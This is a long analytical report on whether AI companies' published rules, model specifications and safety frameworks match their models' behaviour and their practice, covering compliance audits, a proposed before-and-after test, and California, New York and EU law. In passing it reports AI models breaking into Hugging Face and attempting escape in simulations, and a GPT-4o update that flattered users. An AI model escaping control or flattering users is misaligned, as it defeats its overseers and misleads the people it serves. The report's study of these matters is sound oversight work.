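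App stores have more direct power, because they can cut a platform off from its users. Apple removed Parler, a social network with very permissive rules, from its store after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It let Parler return that spring after the company agreed to moderate more. Parler then hid posts it had labelled as hateful in its iPhone app, where Apple could insist on stricter rules, but let other users choose to see them.

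Platforms can also keep a rule and enforce it less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (March 2025) warned that Meta's changes could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including incitement to violence. This figure is a campaign group's estimate of what might happen, not a measurement. But checking whether the ban on incitement was still in the policy text would not reveal this danger.

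### What archives can and cannot detect

Barrett and Kreiss (2019), in *Platform transience*, studied how quickly Facebook changed its policies, procedures and the features it offered during elections. Between January and May 2019 they collected news reports and company documents relating to five countries. They also set up political advertising campaigns on Facebook, without running them, to see which groups an advertiser could target.

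On 14 March 2019 Facebook notified Barrett and Kreiss that it was removing five categories of US users, from "very conservative" to "very liberal". They could find no company post or major news story about the change, and thought they would have missed it if they had not saved campaigns that used those categories. They also could not find a Facebook document confirming that the categories had ever existed. No archive of policy texts would have recorded this change, because Facebook had changed a product rather than a written rule.

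The other case was a button that let users tell friends they had voted. Facebook tested versions of it on American adults in 2010 and used voting records to measure the effect on turnout. It later used the button in other countries, but journalists and researchers could not work out who had seen it or when. Facebook said in 2014 that it had stopped testing the button in the United States, apparently because of bad press.

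Barrett and Kreiss concluded that outside pressure and commercial incentives probably drove many of the changes, but acknowledged that they could not be certain. They urged researchers to save dated copies of whatever they study and recommended *process tracing*, or reconstructing the chain of events behind a decision. This method suits the reversals at Twitter and Meta because the order of events is much of the evidence.

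Researchers now have better records for this work in the Platform Governance Archive, which collects community guidelines, terms of service and privacy policies. HIIG's *Platform Governance Archive v2* describes daily updates covering 18 platforms. According to the archive's *Dataset PGA v2 (Ongoing Collection)*, the collection has run on Open Terms Archive's software since April 2022 and follows nine policies for Twitter and seven for TikTok. Daily copies can show whether a company changed its text before or after an announcement. But they cover only the pages someone has chosen to follow, and Twitter put its COVID-19 notice on an old blog post as well as on a policy page.

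The largest collection of this kind, described in *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), contains 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, spanning over two decades. It includes at most two copies a year from each site, which is enough to study long trends but far too few to date a reversal at Twitter to the day.

They counted an update as significant if two successive copies were at most 95% similar. A tracker that used the same cut-off would miss some important edits. The sentence on deadnaming had nine words, and Twitter's notice about COVID-19 had fourteen. The median privacy policy in 2019 had 1,522 words. Deleting the first from a document of that length, or adding the second to it, would leave the old and new texts more than 99% similar.

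Amos and colleagues also compared the policies with what websites did. Other researchers had found *web beacons*, tiny hidden images that track visitors, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8% of the privacy policies in the 2019 collection mentioned them. The comparison is imperfect because the collection includes many less popular sites, and some policies may leave the explanation to another company's policy. But the policies mentioned cookies, a more familiar tracking method, at close to the measured rate of use, so the gap did not extend to every kind of tracking. A company that never mentioned beacons could start or stop using them without changing its policy text.

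The advocacy group Free Press (2023) found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation in about a year. Over the same period, they laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors. Many of them were on safety teams, but the figure also includes people who did not work on enforcing these rules. The policy count shows that the individual cases were part of a wider retreat but, like the Watchtower's log, it leaves out the policies that the companies kept.

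### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Usage policies are the closest AI equivalent to platform policies, because they also govern what customers may do and a company can rewrite them when its owners, politics or business change. Safety frameworks have some of the same weaknesses. AI companies have also made edits without announcing them, and OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks without needing to edit its framework. The history of platforms suggests that such a reorganisation deserves as much attention as a new version of the text.

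A reversal by one AI developer could also encourage others, as Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Barrett and Kreiss noticed that platforms often followed one another's decisions on content and political advertising.

However, outsiders can detect a change of practice far more easily at a platform than at an AI company. Within a day of someone discovering Twitter's COVID-19 notice, users were posting to test the new limits. Nobody outside an AI company can test whether it would stop training a dangerous model. Platforms also apply their rules constantly, so YouTube's rule left a record of tens of thousands of removals, whereas the conditions for halting AI development may not arise for years after a company promises to do so.

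AI frameworks may give more warning than platform rules did of what could lead to a reversal. The platforms dropped their rules after changes in ownership, politics or public concern, which the rules did not mention. Twitter's rules, for example, gave users no notice of what might end the ban on deadnaming. AI developers face a more predictable pressure, because a commitment becomes harder to keep as their models approach a threshold written into the framework. Some, including OpenAI, also publish escape clauses.

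## Whether model specifications match how models behave

Anyone can check a model specification by asking a released model a question and comparing the answer with what the developer wrote, much as users could post something after Twitter dropped a rule and see what happened. Safety frameworks don't allow this kind of check. Developers also use specifications in training, so if a company changes a clause and means it, its later models should behave differently.

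Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank a model's possible responses, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI wrote only that it would explore how far its models could learn directly from the Model Spec. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary on the first draft, considered this an unusually open statement. OpenAI now trains its models to follow the Spec, though it writes the document mainly for people.

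Experiments confirm that model specifications can change how models behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents discussing their specification before the usual alignment training. Two models could then generalise differently from the same alignment training. *Side Effects of Character Training* compares models trained on different constitutions and finds that most took on the intended traits, along with some unintended ones.

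### How the two companies revise their texts

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The Verge reported that the second version, released in February 2025, was 63 pages long, up from about 10. OpenAI put that version in the public domain and began keeping the source text and old versions in a public repository. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would no longer write a blog post about every update. Anyone following the changes therefore needs the repository's changelog and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which describe most of the revisions below.

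| Date | Main changes to the Model Spec |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Encourages discussion of controversial topics |
| September 2025 | Puts the firmest rules above OpenAI's own system messages; adds rules for agents; changes how models should refuse |
| October 2025 | Adds guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| December 2025 | Adds principles for users under 18 |
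| August 2026 | Removes guidance written for models that did not reason before answering |
| October 2026 | Reorganises the text around five values; adds guidance on memory and human oversight; drops most detailed rules on style |

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. A short gap between the text and the models' behaviour is therefore intended.

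In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked through a marked-up comparison of the October 2026 revision with the previous version. Many passages had been moved or reworded, but Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's history is harder to follow because the constitution it published in January 2026 is very different from its first, published in May 2023. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) describes the first as a simple list of principles and the second as an explanation of the reasons behind them. Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic also made some rules firmer. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) describes the earlier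 versions as softer guidelines and reports that the new text forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity.

Between those two dates Anthropic released several generations of Claude, and outsiders cannot be sure which text it used to train each one. The form of the new constitution also makes testing difficult. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, contrasts it with the Model Spec, a collection of principles and rules that each have a stated level of authority. A tester can pick out one of those rules and check it, which is much harder to do with several pages of reasoning about character.

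### Three provisions over time

The Model Spec loosened most clearly on controversial subjects. In February 2025 OpenAI adopted the principle that no idea is inherently off limits to discuss, as long as the model does not cause significant harm. The spec still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb. The Verge noted that the announcement did not immediately change how ChatGPT behaved, so OpenAI seems to have changed the text before the model's behavior.

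OpenAI has kept its rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's. In February 2025 the order was OpenAI, developer, user. That September, OpenAI split its own authority into two levels but kept developers above users. After the October 2026 rewrite, users still direct the model only within the limits that developers set, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. OpenAI has little reason to drop this rule, because developers are paying customers who want a customer service bot to follow their instructions. The rule's history is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a rule its customers disliked.

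OpenAI removed the third provision, but nothing suggests that the behaviour stopped. It had advised earlier models to show their work before answering problems that needed calculation. In March 2026 it explained that its models now learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Five months later it removed its outdated guidance for older models, presumably including this advice. Someone comparing the two versions would count this as a lost duty, although OpenAI had dropped the instruction because its models no longer needed it.

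### How often models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Stanford University and Virginia Tech, was the first systematic audit. The researchers split the published texts of three companies into separate statements, such as "be rationally optimistic". For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented test situations and wrote prompts, of which the researchers kept 20. They gave the 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers and used other language models to judge whether each answer complied.

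The main measure was whether a company's model followed the company's specification, as judged by a model from the same company. This is a low bar, since a developer has little basis for disputing its own model's reading of the rules.

| Company | Text | Statements | Answers that complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023 constitution | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | April 2025 Model Spec | 46 | 76% |
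| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 23 | 64% |

Some texts are more demanding than others, so these figures should not be read as a ranking. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because, as Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. Chan counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published specifications.

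Some failures resulted from how the specification was worded. Most models scored badly on a clause about preventing imminent harm, under which they should disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which violated the clause's wording but served its purpose because CPR could save a life.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults of this kind. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Adding slanted versions of each request brought the total to more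 than 410,000.

They then measured how much twelve models disagreed. Each answer received a score for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. Finally, three judges from different companies checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec.

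In a random sample of requests, all five OpenAI models failed on the same request only 1.1% of the time, counting answers that the judges found ambiguous as failures. The rate was 5.1% on requests where the models disagreed with one another, and 9.7% in the group with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, and when they read such cases they found principles that contradicted each other. But the models might instead share a defect, since they come from one developer.

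Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they understood a principle differently. The 9.7% figure counts an answer as failing only if a majority of judges objected to it. If one objection is enough, the figure rises to 49.4%.

Clearer questions produce much better agreement. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote multiple-choice questions that a constitution was meant to settle. Given the constitution, one strong model chose the intended answer to 98.3% of a sample of 240 questions. But questions with one clear answer avoid the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues were looking for. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) also addresses contradictions within specifications.

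OpenAI released its own test in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to cover 225 Model Spec clauses. One prompt sets up a "HaikuBot" that must always reply with a single haiku, then has a user ask for three. The model should write only one haiku because developers outrank users. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

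Scores rose from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, though the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the rise was to be expected, because they judged older models against rules that OpenAI wrote or changed after training them. They attribute part of it to real improvement, which is plausible given the 17-point gap. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which makes its top score less reassuring. The prompts were simple and everyday, so the results do not show how the models behave under pressure from a determined user.

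### How a before-and-after test would work

None of these studies scored models against successive versions of the same text. Most of the materials needed to do this are public, and OpenAI's rule on refusals is a good place to start.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, a refusal was typically one sentence that briefly apologized and said the model could not help. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced this with "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as it safely can. A tester could write requests that are partly dangerous, such as a question about mixing cleaning products, and have graders score every answer against both rules without knowing which model wrote it. People should grade some of the answers, because the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed.

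The tester would then send the requests to models from before and after the change. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left them available to developers, and did the same with GPT-5.5 in October. The percentages in these invented results are the share of answers that follow the new rule.

| Result | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) | Likely meaning |
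| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour followed the text | 20% | 20% | 80% | OpenAI changed its models to fit the new rule |
| Behaviour changed first | 20% | 80% | 80% | OpenAI wrote down a change it had already made |
| Behaviour did not change | 20% | 20% | 20% | The new rule is ceremonial, or training failed |

Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 followed the old rule, giving short refusals without judgmental language. OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5, a month before it changed the Spec, so the second row is the most likely result. In that case, the revision accurately described a change OpenAI had already made, but did not cause it.

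The tester also needs a comparison group, because the whole industry may be moving in the same direction. Suppose OpenAI's models go from 20% to 80%, while those of a company that did not change its text go from 30% to 70%. OpenAI's models improved by 60 points and the others by 40, so the general trend does not explain the 20-point difference. Some other change at OpenAI could still explain it.

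Sample size also affects how precise these measurements are. With 20 prompts for a clause, as in SpecEval, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 200 varied prompts, the margin is about seven points. Guo and Wolfe had fewer than three prompts per clause, which is enough for an overall score but gives almost no information about any single rule.

Companies can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did when it updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Testers should therefore record which version they tested and when. The same problem arose when developers replaced framework files but kept the old version number.

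The October 2026 revision added a more important section to test, under which OpenAI's models should stay correctable and should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report. Here too, behaviour may have changed before the text did. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks before publishing the section, and Astra, unlike its predecessor, never tried to break out in OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face incident. But those simulations tested only one kind of misbehaviour, and the Spec already required agents to stay within an agreed scope.

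Clauses that OpenAI changed in response to the public deserve a separate test. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people and revised the Spec where they disagreed with it. Chan warns that a developer could respond to public criticism by editing the specification without changing the model. Comparing the model's behavior before and after a revision would detect this.

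### When a match does not show that the text mattered

Models can satisfy a rule their developer never used. In Ahmed and colleagues' audit, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's models did. Most developers want a model that is honest, polite and unwilling to help with crimes, so a model trained on one company's text will satisfy much of another's. The refusal rule is more informative because only OpenAI had it, and Claude and Gemini models usually broke it.

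Behaviour also improves for reasons unrelated to a specification's wording. Anthropic credits better alignment since Claude Opus 4.5 partly to new safety training and partly to more ordinary improvements in its training data and rewards. Anthropic did not change its public constitution until after that model's release, so a comparison of dates would show behaviour improving before the text changed. Anthropic may have been using an unpublished draft by then, which outsiders could not date.

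A company can also create a match by rewriting the rule. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Correcting a bad rule is sensible, as the CPR example shows. But if a company always edited the text to fit the model, it would score perfectly on every test even though its specification did not constrain the model at all. A tester can guard against this by also scoring new models against the old text.

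### When a mismatch does not show that the promise was empty

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users, contrary to OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals in training. It withdrew the update within days, which it would not have done if the rule against flattery were ceremonial. Developers control models imperfectly, so they often get behaviour they did not intend, as OpenAI did here.

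OpenAI has never promised a perfect match. OpenAI (2025) conceded in the October 2025 version of the Spec that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and it repeated this in the October 2026 version. The admission is honest, but it can excuse almost any failure. It would be more suspicious if several generations of models broke a clear and consistent rule at the same rate while the developer fixed other faults. Chan proposes that developers report how well their models follow each part of the specification and what they do to ensure it, which would help outsiders tell whether a developer is neglecting a rule or finding it hard to implement.

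Chan also warns that a developer under pressure to show good scores in such reports might make its rules vague or leave out the difficult ones. Both companies have moved from detailed rules towards broad values, with good reason, since a list of rules cannot cover every situation. But "care", one of OpenAI's five new values, is harder to test than a rule that fixes the length of a refusal. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and do not show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Tests based on those examples would be easy to pass.

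### Promises that a query cannot reach

In parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI makes commitments about its own conduct. It promises never to use system messages (its hidden instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

This second promise concerns only what OpenAI intends, but outsiders can see behaviour that bears on it. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which look designed to keep people talking. Anyone could have counted those phrases before and after the update, but the count could not show whether OpenAI had rewarded the model for holding people's attention or whether the habit had emerged by accident.

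The September 2025 change to the order of authority has a similar problem. Until then, the firmest rules in the Spec had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages. OpenAI then ranked the rules higher, so that its own messages could no longer override them. This tightened the written policy, but only OpenAI can send system messages, so nobody else can test whether the model would follow the rules when a system message conflicts with them.

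Outsiders also see only some of the models. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6 for biological research to a limited set of approved customers. Its public Spec may also omit details of the policies the company applies. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, where the public could not have questioned them beforehand.

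## Whether legal force turns published text into practice

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. A framework that a company wrote voluntarily, perhaps for display, could therefore become binding without a change in wording. Whether it does depends largely on how companies write their frameworks once breaking them can lead to a fine.

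### What the law requires when a company revises its framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and to review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

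The duty to comply makes a company's own framework legally binding. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

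However, the developer decides most of what it must comply with. Its framework has to cover ten topics, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. SB 53 sets no minimum threshold and does not stop a developer from weakening its own. A developer could loosen a rule the day before a release and publish the new version up to 30 days later.

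New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics and imposes the same duty to justify changes as California's law. An amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be able to define "material modification", which California left undefined.

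Companies can sign a Code of Practice as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets rules for revising safety frameworks. Signatories must include a changelog "describing how and why" they updated the framework, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least every twelve months, they must also assess the framework and record any times they did not follow it.

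Signatories to the Code also commit that they "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. This closely resembles the promise that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic cannot edit the Code, but each signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
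| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account of a change | Justification | Justification | Changelog of "how and why" |
| Deadline and audience | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

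The European date comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

By early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a company for breaking its framework or failing to explain a revision. The simplest plausible case is xAI, whose June 2026 revision contained 44 material changes for which Zhu found no published justification. If xAI meets the revenue threshold, and if Zhu did not overlook a justification, the company missed a deadline at the end of July. California could check this without judging the safety of any model.

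OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguous about the safeguards it required. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception does not cover breaking the framework itself. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, an honest mistake might reduce the penalty, but it would still be a violation. This assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework for legal purposes at the time, which seems likely because the company did not publish its separate compliance document until May.

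SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. Google's update to Deep Think went seven days without one, which could have violated the requirement if the update was a substantial modification. But the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### A reason is not a list

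Zhu argues that existing laws require the wrong document. They require a justification, which explains why a framework changed, but someone who relies on a particular promise needs to know what happened to that promise.

Microsoft's vague changelog entry illustrates the difference. Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting its "update cadence" to "align with regulatory obligations". Because the entry gives a reason, it might well satisfy California's requirement, but nobody could learn from it that Microsoft would now discuss its framework half as often.

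Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*, which would require companies to list every material change and its direction so that readers could check the list against the text. These invented entries show how it would work.

| Change to the framework | Justification a company might offer | Entry under Zhu's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests every three months become tests every six | "We updated our testing programme in light of experience" | Testing interval: weakened, from three months to six |
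| Outside testers "will" have access becomes "may" | The same sentence | Outside access: weakened, from "will" to "may" |
| The company adds a yearly report | "We have improved transparency" | Yearly report: added |

Europe's requirement to explain "how" a framework changed is closer to this, but Zhu thinks a general description would satisfy it. Silent revisions were no rarer after California's duty took effect, though Zhu had only eight revisions to compare.

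The proposal would take little work to follow, because a company has to know what it changed to write the new version. It would also help auditors, who will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard if they have only the current text. The EU's AI Office already receives each update, so it could start measuring silent revisions now.

Zhu recognises that companies could follow an enumeration duty in form only, for instance by publishing a redline that marks every edit without identifying the important ones. They would also classify their own changes and might call a weakening a clarification. But outsiders would at least have a specific statement to dispute.

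### What companies put in the enforceable document

In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the company was the first major AI developer to detail how it would comply. Anthropic said it would use the new document for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

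This creates a useful comparison, because Anthropic had to decide which promises to put in the document that California can enforce.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control, including automated research; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research |
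| Response to dangerous capabilities | A general approach to mitigation | Minimum protections for some thresholds; delay in two situations involving competitors |
| Reporting | A changelog with justifications, within 30 days of a material update | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. California is therefore least able to enforce the most detailed promises.

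But the enforceable document also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed the nuclear and radiological categories from the policy in February 2026 without explaining why. Someone who read only the policy would conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing those risks.

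Anthropic changed its commitment to security audits when it moved it from the old policy to the compliance document. In the old policy, Anthropic undertook to develop plans for audits, which it expected to include independent checks of its threat modelling, sample tests of whether its controls worked, and periodic attacks by "industry-renowned" experts. In the nearest passage of the compliance document, Anthropic states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is firmer because it describes a standing practice instead of an expectation, but it omits most of the detail. A regulator could prove much more easily that Anthropic had held no independent review than that a review had been inadequate.

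Outsiders also have more trouble following changes to the compliance document. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers cannot tell from the changelog whether the tiers became stricter, and they cannot compare the texts because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions. SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions online.

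Zhu treats Anthropic's promise of a changelog as going beyond California's law. The promise is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because the EU Code already requires a changelog.

Legal force has not made Anthropic's threshold for automated research harder to change either. The company reworded the threshold in its voluntary policy in July and revised the compliance document to match.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the document explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements" in California and the EU (ConductAtlas, 2026). This description of what OpenAI does promises nothing new. The Preparedness Framework, with its three instructions to halt development, remained in place.

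If the governance framework adopts those instructions, California could fine OpenAI for ignoring them. If the framework only summarises OpenAI's practices and is the only document that counts as the company's legal framework, OpenAI's most demanding promises remain voluntary. This began to matter in practice in August, when OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the level at which the company had promised to halt.

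### Two explanations for thin compliance documents

Critics argue that a company that avoids the risk of fines for breaking its strictest promises is admitting that it may break them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and Gallagher argues that if the most safety-conscious developer uses its compliance document to minimise its commitments, the rest of the industry will follow. Two months after separating the documents, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which supports the critics' view. In December it had written that the law would ensure commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". However, that sentence was about transparency practices, and Anthropic announced the later change openly.

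Legal caution would produce the same document. A lawyer would recommend general wording even to a company that fully intends to keep its promises, because it can still break a precise one by accident, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late. If a framework contains 20 precise promises, each with an independent 5% chance of an accidental breach in a given year, the company has a 64% chance of at least one violation. If it rewrites them in general terms, so that each has a 0.5% chance of a clear breach, the chance of at least one falls to about 10%.

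The fine is too small to explain much. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, so it would take in the maximum penalty in about 26 minutes. The company has more reason to fear an official finding that it broke its safety rules, or a court order to hand over internal records, though an honest company would want to avoid these too.

The explanations differ on promises that are easy to keep. Caution is a good reason to leave out a promise with an uncertain trigger, such as a pause, but a weaker reason to leave out a simple timetable, such as the one for Risk Reports, which Anthropic has met so far. But Williams and Freund note that the reports seem to overlap with what California and the EU already require companies to tell them, so Anthropic may have seen no need to repeat the promise. A company would give much clearer evidence of its intentions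 by moving a burdensome promise into its enforceable document when no law required it to.

Calling a policy voluntary may also protect a company less than it expects. New York defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which fairly describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A state could argue that the policy is legally a framework whatever the company calls it, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

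SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance document. A company can drop a voluntary promise as long as it doesn't falsely claim to be keeping it. The exception for statements made in good faith limits this protection. If Anthropic had told the public, during the eleven-month gap it later discovered, that all its classifiers were working, it could have argued that it did not know about the gap. But it would also have had to show that the statement was reasonable, so a company could not safely rely on never checking.

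### When compliance structures become the standard

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it clearly, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers had responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed that an employer was paying attention to the law, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

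Meyer and Rowan described organisations adopting rules that outsiders thought proper. Edelman added that organisations can also influence what outsiders, including judges, accept as proper. In 2011, Edelman and colleagues found in a study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 that judges had increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance, without asking whether they worked. Judges did this especially when ruling on things they could not observe.

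AI safety law has the features that worried Edelman. Its key terms are vague, it mostly requires procedures, and it began with structures that companies had designed. New York's legislators wrote that the major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice", and both states ask developers how they incorporate the industry's best practices.

A judge will rarely be able to tell whether a model is dangerous, but can easily see whether its developer has thresholds, a safety committee and a record of tests. A company could have all three and still use tests that miss the danger. If courts counted having them as compliance, a ceremonial framework would gain legal approval with no practical effect.

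Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers the lack of detailed requirements a possible strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical rules, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to accounting, where a non-profit board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the standards. A similar arrangement for AI would address Edelman's concern more directly than a larger fine, because companies would no longer define what counted as compliance.

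### Lawsuits and securities filings

States can also sue over safety claims without using an AI law. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A company can be liable for describing its product misleadingly even if it never made a formal commitment.

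This route is less suited to catastrophic risk. Few chatbot subscribers have read the developer's safety framework, so a state would struggle to show that the framework misled them. The Hugging Face incident gave California a more concrete harm to sue over. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case proceeds, OpenAI may have to produce records of how it applied its safety rules, which would be much better evidence of practice than another version of the framework.

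Investors have stronger rights. When a company first sells shares to the US public, it is liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, even if investors cannot prove that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic used such a filing to declare that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The declaration is still evidence of candour, but the risk of a lawsuit gave the company a reason for disclosure that it would not have had in a blog post.

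Securities law also gives companies a reason to be vague. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about its commitment to compliance were too general for anyone to rely on. The coal company Massey Energy had published specific accident rates as evidence of its safety record. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a court allowed investors to sue over its safety claims, and the case settled for $265 million. Given these cases, a lawyer would advise an AI company to write about "robust safeguards" without giving specific figures.

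### The White House accord and evaluators inside companies

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

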